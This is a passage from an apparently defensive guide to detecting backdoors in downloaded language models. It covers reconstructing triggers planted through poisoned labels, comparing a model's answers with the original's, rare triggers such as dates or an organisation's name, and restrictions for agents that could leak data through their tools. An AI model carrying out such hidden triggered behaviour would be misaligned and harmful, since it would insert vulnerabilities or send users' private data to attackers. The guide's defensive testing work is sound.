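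*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), however, proves that if an attacker installs a backdoor only by labelling training examples, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training to reconstruct the rule that activates it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. This could help investigators who have already collected examples of a trigger, but someone who has just downloaded a model has none. The proof also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

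### A test procedure

The user can combine comparison, testing and restrictions:

1. Find the original model, if there is one, and download it from its publisher at a pinned commit.
2. Compare the checksums, or the weights if the model is a fine-tuned version.
3. Give both models the same prompts and compare their answers.
4. Repeat the tests on the exact quantized file that will go into use.
5. Run a trigger scanner if one supports the model.
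6. Restrict what the model may do, in case the tests missed something.

Two identical copies of a model should give nearly identical answers when run in the same software with random sampling turned off. Fine-tuned and quantized versions word their answers differently, so it makes more sense to compare rates, such as how often the model refuses, mentions a brand or writes insecure code. About 100 prompts are enough to reveal a large change. With that many, a fall in the share of secure code from 71.5% to 36.1%, as happened for Llama in Q4_K_M, would be about five times its standard error. Finding a change of 2 points would take thousands of prompts.

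Adding prompts helps much less when the trigger is rare. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 1,000 of them will miss it 90% of the time, and a random secret string will probably never come up. The user can improve the odds of finding a trigger by including text an attacker might choose, such as the organisation's name, its usual system prompt and future dates. One of Microsoft's test triggers was a line giving the current year as 2024.

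The test of the quantized model should use the same program, chat template and settings as the finished system. For Kimi K2.7 Code, good answers from Moonshot's online service are little evidence of how someone else's 4-bit GGUF file will behave. If the team switches from a 4-bit file to a 5-bit one, it has to repeat the test, because the weights will be rounded differently.

A scanner also needs to be tested before a team trusts its result on an unknown model. Hughes and colleagues have released their backdoored models, so a team can measure how many of them its scanner detects and how often it flags clean models.

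The restrictions should match what a backdoor could do in the particular job:

| Job | Possible harm | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Slanted or inserted content | A person reads the text before publication |
| Writing code | Hidden vulnerabilities | Code analysis and human review before anyone uses the code |
| Filtering harmful messages | Harmful messages labelled as safe | A second filter from a different developer |
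| Handling email or files as an agent | Private data sent to an attacker | Access to only the necessary files, and approval before anything goes out |

The container from the test load doesn't prevent these harms, because the harmful output leaves through the same channel as the useful output. Agents need the tightest limits. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines backdoored models that leak data through the tools they can use. The attacker may not need access to the system, since a trigger could arrive in an email or web page the agent reads. An agent that reads outside text should therefore need a person's approval before it can both open private files and send messages in the same session.
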